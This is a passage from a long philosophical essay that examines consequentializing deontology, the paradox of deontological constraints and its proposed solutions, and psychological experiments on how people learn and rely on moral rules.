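Dreier has argued that no real disagreement is left, because the original theory and the rewritten one state the same fact in two ways, like 212 degrees Fahrenheit and 100 degrees Celsius. This doesn't help consequentialists much, because if rewriting Ross's theory makes him a consequentialist, the same method makes Bentham a Kantian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that right acts are those that show proper respect for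 humanity, and that an act shows this respect if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

Alicorn calls the rewritten theory a "consequentialist doppelganger" and compares it to confusing having a kidney with having a spine. Even if all animals with spines had kidneys and all animals with kidneys had spines, so that you could always identify one group by looking for the other trait, the two traits would still be different. Similarly, two theories can forbid exactly the same acts for different reasons. Schroeder makes this point against Dreier in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, and adds that the rewritten theory may have to make implausible claims about value. To rewrite an absolute ban on lying, for example, you would have to treat your own lie now as infinitely worse than other people's lies.

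Ross and Carritt had already raised a related objection. They thought that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking the promise was wrong. On their view, a theory that explains the wrongness by the badness gets the order of explanation backwards.

Portmore aims for more than a new notation. He thinks an agent's reasons for acting come from reasons to prefer some outcomes to others, and he adjusts his judgments about outcomes and acts together until they fit. This can lead him to reject some common moral judgments, so his view isn't trivial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who take this approach say you should prefer keeping your own promise because you have a special responsibility for what you do. That reason doesn't depend on how well past promises turned out, so even if the approach is correct, it doesn't support the stored-estimate account.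 Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, doubts that the approach keeps what made consequentialism attractive. He traces that attraction to a view of action on which only outcomes matter, which leaves no room for a difference between killing and letting die.

### Theories that resist rewriting

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that the recipe has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is a single ranking of possible worlds, from worse to better, and that right acts are those that lead to the best available world. He proves that a moral theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions.

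The first is that the same options are right for everyone. Suppose the choice is between a world in which only you break a promise and a world in which only I do. Under a theory that requires each of us to keep our own promises, you should choose the second world and I should choose the first, and no single ranking can support both choices. Dreier and Portmore allow each agent a separate ranking. Brown replies that each person would then have a different thing to maximise, instead of there being one thing called the good.

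The second condition is that at least one option is always right. An absolutist theory might forbid every violation of a right and also allow for situations in which a person can't avoid violating one. Every option in those situations would be wrong, but if there are finitely many options, at least one must have an outcome at least as good as any other.

The third condition is that if one option is right and another is wrong in the same situation, the second can never become right while the first is still available. Brown's example is a theory that permits any act producing at least 80% of the greatest possible well-being. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the cut-off is 96, so producing 100 is right and producing 80 is wrong. If an option producing 60 replaces the one producing 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so producing 100 and producing 80 are both right. A single ranking can't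 place 100 above 80 in one situation and level with it in the other.

Brown's limits show that consequentialism has real content, but they don't make it easier to support the stored-estimate account by rewriting other theories as consequentialist. A theory with side constraints fails the first condition, so on Brown's definition it remains a rival to consequentialism. A silly theory can still meet all three conditions. For example, someone who says that the best world is the one with the fewest bare heads on Tuesdays has a single ranking of worlds, and can claim that a rule requiring hats on Tuesdays is a good guide to it.

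The stored-estimate account is informative only if its defenders choose a measure of outcomes that doesn't mention the rules, such as happiness or the number of people who survive. Moral rules could do badly by that measure, so finding that they do well would be evidence that results helped to shape them. But the secret transplant also does better by such a measure, since five people survive instead of one, and defenders again have to explain why the young man's refusal doesn't matter in itself.

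## Why a constraint forbids one violation that would prevent five

In the surgeon case, disease threatens the five patients, so a deontologist can say that nobody violates their rights if the surgeon refuses to operate. That answer doesn't help if five gunmen are each about to murder a different innocent person, and you can stop them all only by murdering a sixth. Deontologists generally think you must not do it. But if murder is so wrong, it seems odd that you should let five murders happen when you could commit one instead.

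Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Hurley explains in *Paradox of Deontology* (2013) that it arises for injuring and lying as well as killing, and that two prevented violations are enough to raise it. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), Scheffler asked, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

Nozick saw the same problem in a possible theory he called a "utilitarianism of rights", whose goal is to minimise the total amount of rights violations. In his example, someone punishes a man he knows to be innocent to stop a mob from killing people and burning their homes. The theory treats a violation as bad in itself, whatever its effect on anyone's happiness, but it would still require killing one person to prevent five killings. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which forbid violating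 a right even to prevent more violations.

### Where the positions separate

Killing an innocent person almost always has terrible results, so an agent who learned from past cases would store a large negative value for it, say −100. In the gunmen case, killing one person prevents five murders. If each murder counts as −100, killing totals −100 and refusing totals −500. But the stored value for killing is still −100, so the agent recoils from it. On the stored-estimate account, this aversion is wrong in this case, at least if the agent can be sure of the facts. If the constraint comes from the standing of the person the agent would have to kill, refusing is correct.

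Supporters of the utilitarianism of rights can agree with deontologists that rights matter apart from any benefit they bring, and still agree with Smart that you should kill the sixth person. So deontologists can't defend the constraint just by insisting that violations are very bad. They have to explain why the sixth person's right is more than one item in a total of six.

### The clash with ordinary rationality

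Philippa Foot thought the paradox depended on a misuse of the word "better". If you can rescue either a small group or a large one, benevolence favours the large group, and it makes sense to call its rescue the better outcome. But justice rules out some acts in advance. Foot held that the claim that a world containing such an act and its results would be "better" has no clear meaning in ordinary moral thought. If she is right, the deontologist is not choosing a worse outcome over a better one.

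Scheffler was not convinced by Foot's charge that consequentialists are talking nonsense or assuming their own theory. He noted that people who reject consequentialism often say that violating someone's rights would have better results in a particular case, and they seem to understand one another. He also pointed out that the puzzle doesn't require a ranking of whole outcomes. It requires only that fewer murders will happen if you kill, and that it is morally better for no murders to happen than for any to happen. And if Foot were right, it would be hard to explain why the puzzle troubles so many people who aren't consequentialists.

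A constraint can forbid one violation even when committing it would prevent five others. Scheffler thought this troubles people because they all accept what he called maximizing rationality. If you have a goal, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose the better option, other things being equal. People reason like this about their money and health, so someone can find constraints puzzling without being a consequentialist.

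A deontologist can still question whether this reasoning covers everything people do. Sophie Grace Chappell, in *Intuition, System, and the “paradox” of deontology*, observes that the paradox is easy to construct once you assume that the role of agency is to bring about goodness. On this assumption, if it is good for people to respect constraints, you should break one whenever that leads people to respect more of them. But someone can reject the assumption. Scheffler agreed that rationality may include more than maximizing, but he thought a defender of constraints has to say what else it includes, because maximizing comes as naturally to people as constraints do.

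### Whose violations count

One common defence is that duties are agent-relative, which means they give each person a different aim. Your aim is that you do not kill, and each gunman's is that he does not kill. If you refuse to kill one person to stop the five gunmen, you have done your duty even though they fail in theirs.

Scheffler compared this with egoism. An egoist can say without paradox that everyone should pursue their own advantage, even if fewer people succeed as a result, because an egoist doesn't claim to judge acts from a wider point of view. Deontologists do, because they think you should respect a constraint even when breaking it would benefit you, on the grounds that violations are objectionable from a moral point of view that takes in more than your interests. From that point of view, five murders look more objectionable than one. Your personal aim of not killing seems to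 derive from the general objection to killing, so it is strange to pursue the aim in a way that leads to more killing. Scheffler defended a permission to give your own projects extra weight, which explains why you don't always have to minimise violations, but he could not find a similar argument for forbidding you to minimise them.

The defence also runs into trouble when one person commits all the violations. Suppose you hid a bomb yesterday that will kill five people. You now regret it, but you can save them only by pushing a bystander onto the bomb. If your aim is to kill as few people as possible, you should push, since you will then have killed one person instead of five. But a constraint against killing is supposed to forbid this. *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of lecture slides, says more generally that you must not violate a constraint now even if you will otherwise violate it many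 times later. The philosopher Christa Johnson calls this the intrapersonal paradox of deontology. A defender could narrow the aim to what you do at this moment, but it is hard to see why this moment should matter so much more than the rest of your life.

Now suppose that all the violations would fall on one person. Five thugs are each about to break one of Maria's ribs, and you can stop them only by breaking her finger. Nozick's argument from separate lives doesn't apply, because the person you would harm is also the person you would help. You may break her finger if she agrees, and probably also if she is unconscious. But if she is awake and refuses, her refusal is a real reason not to do it. The constraint therefore seems to protect Maria's say over her own body, and not just your interest in avoiding wrongdoing. Her refusal can't matter only as evidence about the results, because everyone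 in this example already knows them.

### Aiming at evil

Otsuka (2011) writes in *Are deontological constraints irrational?* that most deontologists ultimately rely on a doctrine going back to St Paul, that it is morally objectionable to do evil so that good will come of it. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, tried to explain what is special about doing evil for that reason. In his example, you have a car accident on a lonely road at night, and your passengers are badly hurt. You find an old woman looking after her small grandchild in the only house nearby. She has a car, but you frighten her, and she locks herself in the bathroom. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted the child's arm outside the door.

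Nagel bases his explanation on what it means to aim at something. If you aim at the child's pain, you adjust what you do to produce it, so if the child doesn't cry out, you have to twist the child's arm harder. Normally a child's pain is a reason to stop, but here you treat it as a sign of progress. Nagel thought that evil ought to repel us, and that a person who aims at it, even for a good end, does the opposite of what its badness gives them reason to do. Someone who throws the switch in the trolley case does not aim at evil in this way. If the workman on the side track jumped clear, the person who threw the switch would be delighted and would not need to do anything differently.

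This handles the bomb case better than a personal goal of killing as few people as possible. If you push the bystander, you are aiming at an evil now, and your earlier crime doesn't change that. But the five gunmen are aiming at evil too, and an outside observer would rather see one person do so than five. Nagel accepted that things would turn out better if you twisted the child's arm. He thought the reason against it came from the point of view of the person acting, and that an objective view of the world could not entirely replace this point of view. He describes the conflict well but does not show that the agent's point of view should take priority.

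Nagel's account also leaves out some acts that most people would condemn. Suppose you are driving five injured people to hospital, and a person with a trapped foot is blocking the only road. You don't need this person to die, and you would be glad if they survived being run over. Most people would still say you may not drive on.

### Inviolability

Kamm (1992), in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status*, connects constraints with the idea of a person as an end in itself. Her explanation starts with the potential victim. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not harm him or her for the sake of other goals. Inviolability is a moral status that consists of what it is permissible to do to someone, regardless of what anyone actually does.

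If it were permissible to kill the sixth person to stop the gunmen, it would be permissible to kill anyone in that position, so everyone, including all six people, would be less inviolable. If it is impermissible, all six have the higher status, including the five whom the gunmen murder. The gunmen wrong their victims but can't make it permissible to treat them that way. Killing one person can reduce the number of murders, but it can't make people more inviolable, because the permission to kill would itself make them less so.

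Kamm's appeal to inviolability is the most promising answer to the utilitarianism of rights. Violations are events that an agent can count and try to reduce, but an agent can't produce more or less inviolability, so there is nothing to maximise. Her account also fits the bomb case, because the bystander's status doesn't depend on who planted the bomb, and Maria's case, because Maria can permit what would otherwise violate her. If Kamm is right, she has found what Scheffler was looking for, a fact about persons to which a moral theory gives enough weight only if it includes constraints.

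Shelly Kagan objected that people could have a different status, which he called saveability. If you may kill one person to save five, others may do more to save each of us. Greater inviolability therefore means less saveability, and Kamm has to show that inviolability matters more. She can say that if others may use a person whenever that would save enough people, the person's standing depends on other people's needs. The gunmen's victims might answer that a rule against saving them this way doesn't show much respect for them either.

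Showing that inviolability would be a fine status to have also does not show that we have it, just as nobody becomes immortal because immortality would be good. Kamm's argument works better as an account of what constraints express, for people who already find them compelling, than as a proof for people who do not. It therefore answers the charge that constraints make no sense, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks people find constraints compelling only because of a stored aversion.

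### What bystanders should want

Agent-relative duties have an awkward implication for onlookers. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, Chappell (2021) imagines a deontologist called Ard who watches someone hesitate on the footbridge and shouts, "Push! Push! Push!" The other person tells Ard to do it himself, but Ard refuses because killing would be wrong. He admits it would be just as wrong for the other person, but says this is no concern of his.

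Kieran Setiya avoids this result by holding that, in general, if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either. Tom Dougherty had earlier formulated constraints so that everyone has the same aim, which is to ensure that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others. On such a view, everyone should prefer that the five murders happen rather than that you prevent them by killing a sixth person.

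Setiya concludes that even a consequentialist need not kill. Chappell's *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) reports that Setiya defines consequentialism as two claims: you should choose an act whose consequences you should prefer to those of every alternative, and who you are does not affect which consequences you should prefer. Someone who prefers the five murders to the one killing that would prevent them can accept both claims. But this does not help the stored-estimate account, because the preference already includes the constraint and does not come from counting who lives and who dies.

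Setiya defends the preference by considering how events unfold. At the start, the five will die unless somebody kills the sixth person. He thinks this is already as bad as a situation in which they will simply die: "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done." Killing the sixth person then makes things worse.

Chappell (2017) objected in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* that the badness has to multiply. If an ordinary murder has a badness of 1, killing one person to prevent five murders must be worse than 5, say 6. Suppose five people are each about to commit such a preventive killing, for a total badness of 30. If you may not kill one person to stop them, your killing has to be worse than 30. At the next level, it has to be worse than 150. It is hard to believe that killing someone gets worse the more killings it prevents.

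A reply in the comments defends Setiya's position. On this view, calling an outcome "worse" only means that people should prefer the alternative. The figures sound absurd because we assume that an outcome's badness is the sum of the badness of its parts, an assumption a deontologist can reject. This removes the absurd totals, but the preference still rests entirely on the judgment that you should not kill.

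Cox and Hammerton (2021) argue in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* that Setiya's proposal fails to capture some features of constraints. They think that in one of their cases, anyone should prefer a certain outcome, but the agent's reason to prefer it derives from a reason specific to the agent. If that is true of constraints in general, your duty not to kill is the reason bystanders should want you not to kill, so their preference can't explain the duty.

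### A new paradox

Chappell then turned Setiya's principle against constraints. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) compares four ways the gunmen case could end. If an ordinary murder again has a badness of 1, the scores are as follows.

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| You do nothing, and the gunmen murder five people | −5 |
| You kill the sixth person, and this prevents the five murders | below −5 |
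| You kill the sixth person to prevent the murders, but fail, and all six die | −6 or above |
| You murder the sixth person for fun, and all six die | −6 |

If doing nothing while five people are murdered scores −5, killing one person to save them must score lower, because deontologists think you should do nothing and so should prefer that outcome. Killing one person and failing to save the five can't score below −6, because killing someone in an attempt to save others is surely no worse than killing for fun. Success is therefore less than 1 point better than failure, even though it saves five people from being murdered. Chappell's *Preference and Prevention* (2022) concludes that people who accept constraints cannot treat it as very important whether the attempt succeeds, and so fail to take killing seriously.

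Setiya's remark about the damage being done would explain why the difference is small, but Chappell takes it as an admission that saving the five achieves little. That conclusion seems unacceptable, because once the sixth person is dead, any decent observer will desperately hope that the other five survive.

Other deontologists can deny that they must prefer the five murders. A commenter on Chappell's *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) suggested that Kantians, among others, separate what they prefer to do from what they prefer to happen, so they can think an outcome less disastrous and still refuse to bring it about. Another commenter, Angra, imagined six people who each want to commit murder for fun. If the sixth succeeds, he will make the other five fail. It seems natural to prefer one murder to five, although the sixth murderer acts as wrongly as anybody could. Chappell found this preference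 intuitive and was not immediately sure how to reconcile it with what deontologists should say about other cases.

In *Preferring to Act Wrongly*, Chappell argues that a deontologist who thinks you ought not to kill the sixth person, but that it would be preferable overall if you did, seems to regard the constraint as unimportant. Similarly, someone on a diet can feel tempted by chocolate cake, but if she thinks eating it would be preferable all things considered, she must regard the diet as less important. This is a fair criticism if the importance of a constraint consists in how much people should want others to respect it. Kamm and Thomson instead measure its importance by what the victim can demand of you, and the sixth person can demand that you not kill, whatever an onlooker hopes for.

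A deontologist can also accept the order of the four outcomes but reject the scores. When you decide whether to kill, the sixth person's claim prevents you from using the benefit to the five as a justification. Once the killing is over, nobody has a claim against your hoping that it saves the five, so their lives count in full. The same benefit then has different weight in different comparisons, so no single set of numbers can represent them all. This departs from maximizing rationality, but anybody who believes in side constraints has already accepted that departure.

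### Protection that everyone would give up

Chappell has another argument that doesn't depend on ranking killings. Behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which position they would occupy, all six people would have a reason to favour the killing, as in the surgeon case. Chappell adds that deontologists claim to respect people, but that it is a strange sort of respect to impose on them, for their own sake, a protection that each would rationally waive if the others did too.

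If the six had really agreed in advance to let you kill whichever of them was unlucky, most deontologists who think rights can be waived could accept the argument. But a person who would have waived a right has not necessarily waived it, just as Ted still has to ask Ed for a release even if Ed would be rational to give it. The veil gives us a reason to let people make such agreements, but the person you are about to kill may never have made one.

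Some philosophers have developed a compromise called ex-ante deontology, which permits harming someone when, given what anyone knows at the time, the act improves everybody's prospects. Suppose six people are locked in suitcases, five on a trolley track and one on a bridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge will stop the trolley and cut each person's risk of death from five in six to one in six, so ex-ante deontology requires you to push. It forbids pushing if the suitcase is transparent and you can see whom you would kill.

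A 2026 forum post, *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, raises a problem for ex-ante deontology. Suppose the suitcase is so heavy that it takes an hour to push, and after half an hour you will be able to see who is inside. Ex-ante deontology tells you to start pushing, then stop when you see the person. The five die anyway, and the person in the suitcase suffers a frightening half-hour for nothing. At the start, all six would have wanted you to wear a blindfold so that you would keep pushing.

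A stricter deontologist can avoid changing course by refusing to push even when nobody knows who is in the suitcase, unless all six have actually agreed. This position is consistent, but it leaves each of them with a five in six chance of death because nobody could ask them.

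## What experiments show about how people learn and use moral rules

The claim that a stored aversion explains the appeal of side constraints is a psychological one, so psychologists can test it. Much of their research starts from the difference between people's judgments about the switch and footbridge cases. From 2001 onwards, Joshua Greene and other psychologists explained this difference with a dual-process theory. On this theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off an automatic emotional reaction, which competes with slower reasoning about the number of lives at stake. The thought of throwing a switch sets off much less emotion, so people usually follow the reasoning.

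### From emotion to learning

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Crockett each proposed that the two processes are forms of learning, one model-free and the other model-based. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, explains why the contrast between emotion and reasoning dissatisfied Cushman. Both answers to the footbridge case involve feeling, since someone who would push the man has to care about the five people as well as count them. Cushman thought the real difference was that people attach value to outcomes in one process and to acts in the other.

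On this proposal, most people have a low stored value for pushing someone, because the pushes they have seen on playgrounds and in films usually led to tears or punishment, but they have no such value for throwing a switch. People also store values for the smaller goals within a plan, such as opening the fridge to get cheese for a sandwich. In the footbridge case, one of the smaller goals is to harm a person, and pursuing that goal has usually ended badly, while in the switch case the smaller goal is only to divert a trolley.

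Crockett explained the second difference in another way. When people think through the results of an act, they tend to break off a line of thought once it leads to something horrible, which Crockett calls pruning the decision tree. Suppose that saving five people is worth +5, killing one is worth −1, and pruning halves the weight of the first horrible outcome and of everything that follows from it. In the switch case, the death and the rescue are on separate branches, so only the death is halved, and throwing the switch is worth 5 − 0.5, or 4.5. If the switch instead opens a trapdor that drops a large man in front of the trolley, the rescue follows from the death, so both are halved, and the act is worth 2.5 − 0.5, or 2. If a general reluctance to kill subtracts 3 points from each act, people will accept the first and reject the second, although both involve the same movement and the same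 number of deaths.

Cushman and three colleagues had already found signs of an aversion to acts themselves. In 2012 they asked people to carry out pretend violence, such as smacking a baby doll against a table or pointing a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. The reaction was stronger in people who performed the acts than in people who only watched. If it had come from imagining a real injury, watching should have had much the same effect. Like the sated rats, these people reacted to an act even though they knew its usual result would not follow.

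In 2014 Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman linked this aversion to moral judgment. They asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, a violent act with no bad outcome, and about seeing a football player break a leg, a bad outcome without a violent act. People who disliked the pretend acts more were more likely to reject harming one person to save several. Their dislike of bad outcomes did not predict this. But as Ayars points out, the study found only a correlation. Someone who takes the rule against harming people very seriously might for that reason both hate the pretend stabbing and condemn harming one person to save several. The aversion would then come from the rule, whereas Cushman's proposal requires the reverse.

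### The two-step task

Psychologists need to watch people learn in order to find out where such values come from. They often use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, turned it into a moral dilemma. Participants imagine controlling a railway junction as a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens approaches. They can send it towards a reservoir, where it may give 100 people a disease that kills about 2% of its victims, or down a track that the authorities have closed, where it may kill a colleague. The first choice obeys the rules, but the second risks one life instead of an expected two.

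The participant chooses a track for the wagon, but a faulty computer carries out the order 70% of the time and does the opposite the other 30%. Either track can then lead to a good or bad outcome, with probabilities that drift slowly over the experiment. The participant sees what happened and chooses again, making 125 choices in all.

The computer's errors make it possible to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Suppose you choose the reservoir, but the computer sends the wagon down the closed track and your colleague jumps clear. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the reservoir again, because that choice was followed by a good result. A model-based learner concludes that the closed track has become safer and that choosing it is the best way to send the wagon there. If all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and a good result counts as +1, the model-free learner raises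 the value of choosing the reservoir to 0.2. The model-based learner gives the value of 0.2 to the closed track. The wagon reaches that track with probability 0.7 if you choose it and 0.3 if you choose the reservoir, so the first choice is worth 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the second only 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06.

| What happened last time | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Computer obeyed, good result | repeats the choice | repeats the choice |
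| Computer obeyed, bad result | switches | switches |
| Computer made an error, good result | repeats the choice | switches |
| Computer made an error, bad result | switches | repeats the choice |

The 130 participants used both kinds of learning. When the computer had worked correctly, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. If the effects of the two kinds of learning simply add together, each shifted choices by about 1.6 percentage points. These effects add up to the 3.2-point gap when the computer worked and cancel out when it didn't. In a more detailed statistical model, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%.

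These effects are small compared with the participants' strong tendency to repeat their last choice. Because the dilemma never changed, Tahmasebi and colleagues could not rule out that people were learning only which key to press or where to send a wagon, rather than anything more general about following rules.

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020), participants chose between pictures that led, with some probability, to real electric shocks, for themselves in some blocks and for a stranger in others. Each person later received 10% of the shocks that had built up for them. The 36 people analysed each made 272 choices. The average weight of model-based learning was 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. Most of the difference came from what people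 did after a shock. They were more likely to abandon their last choice if the shock was for the stranger, whether or not that choice was to blame.

This is some evidence that people learn to avoid harming others partly by habit, though the sample was small. But the participants were learning which pictures led to shocks. They must already have thought it was bad to shock a stranger, since otherwise they would have had no reason to change their choices on the stranger's behalf. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people learn to follow a rule against harm than of how they come to accept one.

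### Learning whether to trust the rules

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested whether people can learn from the outcomes of their decisions how much to rely, in general, on moral rules or on cost–benefit reasoning. In four experiments, 2,328 people each faced 13 dilemmas based on real events and saw the outcome of each decision before the next dilemma. In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man who has frozen on a rope ladder is blocking everyone below him. Participants had to decide whether to push him off.

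For half the participants, following cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well and obeying the rule always turned out badly. If they pushed the man, he died but the others escaped. If they didn't, everyone drowned. For the other half, the results were reversed. If they pushed the man, his foot caught and he took the ladder down with him. If they didn't, he soon fell off by himself and the others climbed to safety.

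In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last when that option kept succeeding. The share fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when following the rules kept succeeding. The rule required people to act in some dilemmas and to hold back in others, so they could not have produced this pattern just by learning to say yes or no.

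The lesson also affected other decisions. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research. The researchers carried out one participant's decision with real money. People who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity an average of £97.70, compared with £86.73 from those who had seen the rules succeed. In a larger repeat with more charities, the average difference was too small to detect reliably, but it was clear among participants whose earlier choices suggested they had learned about rules and cost-benefit reasoning in general. In the fourth experiment, the same effect appeared in a seemingly unrelated study, on average about two hours later, so participants were probably not just trying to please the experimenters.

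People learned this general lesson more often when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded than when the rules did. In the three experiments where Maier and colleagues modelled individual choices, 86% to 93% of the first group seemed to have learned about the two strategies, compared with 28% to 42% of the second. This may be because cost-benefit reasoning is one method, while the rules differed between dilemmas. For example, someone who finds that it was right not to push a man off a ladder has learned little about whether to buy stolen bank records to catch tax evaders.

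Participants changed their estimates of how likely each strategy was to turn out well, which is a sign of model-based learning. If they had been storing new aversions, their discomfort at imagining themselves firing a fake gun at someone should have differed between groups, but it did not. Thirteen short stories may be too few to change an aversion built over a lifetime. Still, the experiments show people who already know moral rules learning how far to trust them, which is closer to the sailor checking how often the almanac is wrong. They do not show people learning the rules themselves in the way the rat learned to press the lever.

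Maier and colleagues conclude that at most about 5% of people are strictly deontological, because the choices of at least 95% fitted some form of learning from outcomes. That follows only if a deontologist can never learn from outcomes. Ross recognised a duty to improve other people's lives, so he would have had good reason to pay attention when pushing the man kept failing to save anybody. After 12 dilemmas in which obeying the rule always led to disaster, 31.8% of the group still obeyed it in the thirteenth. Some of them may have been slow learners and others may have thought that the rule mattered for its own sake, but we can't tell the two apart from their choices alone.

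The lesson people draw also depends on which results they notice. *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lieder, describes further evidence that selective attention, for example to how a past decision affected distant people, controls this kind of learning. Two people could therefore learn different rules from the same events.

### Ayars's objections

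Ayars raised three objections to explaining deontological judgments by model-free learning. The first is that people find many acts aversive without thinking them wrong. If an armed robber threatens Sam and the other customers in a café, Sam may never want to enter a café again, but he won't think it wrong for other people to drink coffee there. The people who smacked a doll against a table didn't think they had done anything wrong either. Ayars suggests that people judge an act wrong only if they recognise that it breaks a rule. If so, a stored aversion might make the rule feel more serious, but it couldn't replace the rule.

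This is a strong objection to the idea that a moral rule is only a negative value attached to an act. It is weaker against Mill's version of the stored-estimate account, because Mill thought people learned rules from their elders and held them as beliefs about the effects of acts.

Second, if people learned from experience to condemn pushing, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Ayars found little evidence of this. About 90% of people condemn the push in the footbridge case, and so do children as young as three. Boys use more physical force than girls and see more violence on screen, but in a study of 8,778 people, men were only slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person. People from different cultures and levels of education also gave similar answers, although they had probably seen very different amounts of violence.

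The learning rule provides a partial reply. In the earlier example of truthful answers, the stored value came within 10% of the average outcome after eleven cases. If a dislike of pushing builds up as fast, a child who has seen eleven pushes and a child who has seen a hundred should dislike pushing about equally, provided the pushes turned out equally badly on average. If boys more often get what they want by pushing, the slight difference between men and women is in the direction the account predicts. But the study didn't measure how the participants' own pushes had turned out, so this is more a way to reconcile the account with the data than evidence for it.

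If people learned that pushing is bad from typical pushes, an unusual way of pushing should seem less bad to them. Greene and colleagues found that people were just as likely to condemn knocking the man off the bridge with a long pole as pushing him by hand, though few of them can have seen anyone use a pole that way. Light pushes rarely hurt anyone, so a very light push should also seem less bad than a hard one, even if the man were standing right at the edge. Ayars doubts that it would.

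The third objection concerns intention. Cushman compares the goal of harming a person with the goal of diverting a train, and harming a person has certainly had worse results. But someone who throws the switch also knows that a person will die. To explain why people judge the two cases differently, Cushman has to show either that people store values only for harm they intend, or that intended harm has usually turned out worse than harm they merely foresaw. The first claim is doubtful because people with a strong aversion to pretend violence were also slightly more likely to reject throwing the switch. The second is doubtful because victims suffer in both cases, and culprits usually do too. A child who pulls a toy off a crowded shelf, knowing the other toys will fall and break, gets into trouble even without meaning to break them.

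Ayars accepts that this objection applies less to Crockett, who explains the difference by pruning rather than past rewards. But if Crockett is right, people distinguish between means and side effects because a reflex interrupts their reasoning about the present case, not because of any stored estimate.

### Rules learned from examples

Shaun Nichols and several colleagues, including Ayars, have suggested another way children could learn the distinction. When a parent says "don't break your sister's toys", the child has to work out whether the rule forbids only breaking them or also letting them get broken. The narrow rule covers fewer events, so if every example the child hears involves somebody breaking something, the narrow rule becomes more likely.

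Suppose that half the events the wide rule forbids are cases of letting something happen, and that adults draw their examples at random from whatever the rule forbids. The chance that five examples in a row would all be cases of doing something is then 1 in 32 under the wide rule and 100% under the narrow one. After five such examples, a child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should be 97% confident of the narrow one.

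Nichols and colleagues found that adults make inferences of this kind when they learn unfamiliar rules from a few examples. They also found that when adults tell young children what is wrong, nearly all the examples are things somebody did. From these examples of forbidden acts, children could reasonably conclude that morality treats doing harm differently from allowing it, without being born with that idea or adding up consequences.

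People can even learn rules that have no point. Participants in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* received feedback on which behaviours were morally correct, according to rules the researchers had made up. They settled on a response within 30 trials and kept applying the rules after the feedback stopped. In terms of learning theory, approval was their reward. If children learn many of their rules from approval, those rules will track good consequences only as far as adults' approval does. Mill could accept this, because he thought adults' rules summarised long experience. Experiments on individual learners don't test that historical claim, and the rules could also have come from bargains or religious traditions.

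Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell think that people adjust their moral beliefs mainly to make them coherent. When a case is hard, people change their views about the principles, the facts and the people involved until these fit together, so a judgment about one case can change a principle, as well as the reverse. Powell, Zachary Horne and John Hummel asked people about a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the act that would do the most good. Many of these people had endorsed the principle of doing the most good, and they endorsed it less strongly after thinking about the dilemma. The change lasted several hours.

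The participants in this experiment revised a moral belief after one imaginary case, without seeing any outcomes, because they noticed that the belief conflicted with another one they held. Moral philosophers try to do the same when they discuss the secret transplant. Learning from results is therefore only one way people change their moral rules. They also change them by noticing conflicts between their beliefs, which the stored-estimate account leaves out.

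### When people have more than two answers

Most dilemmas offer only two answers, so researchers tend to classify people as deontological or utilitarian depending on which one they choose. Ricardo Guzmán, Leda Cosmides and colleagues used a dilemma with a range of answers, in which one country is certain to win a war and bombing civilians would end it sooner. Participants could choose any amount of bombing, and for every four civilians it killed, about six fewer soldiers would die. Someone following a strict rule against killing civilians would choose no bombing, while someone who wanted to save the most lives would choose the maximum. Many people chose something in between, and they changed their answers consistently when the researchers changed the numbers of lives at stake.

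The researchers concluded that people have a single system for balancing moral values, and that a dual-process theory cannot explain the compromises. If an emotional reaction and a calculation compete and only one determines the choice, people should choose one extreme or the other. Adding the two together with fixed weights does not produce a compromise either. If each soldier saved counts as +1 and each civilian killed as −*w*, saving six more soldiers by killing four more civilians changes the total by 6 − 4*w*. The best choice is then as much bombing as possible if *w* is below 1.5, and none if it is above 1.5. A compromise makes sense only if the weights change as the numbers rise, for instance if each further civilian death seems worse than the last.

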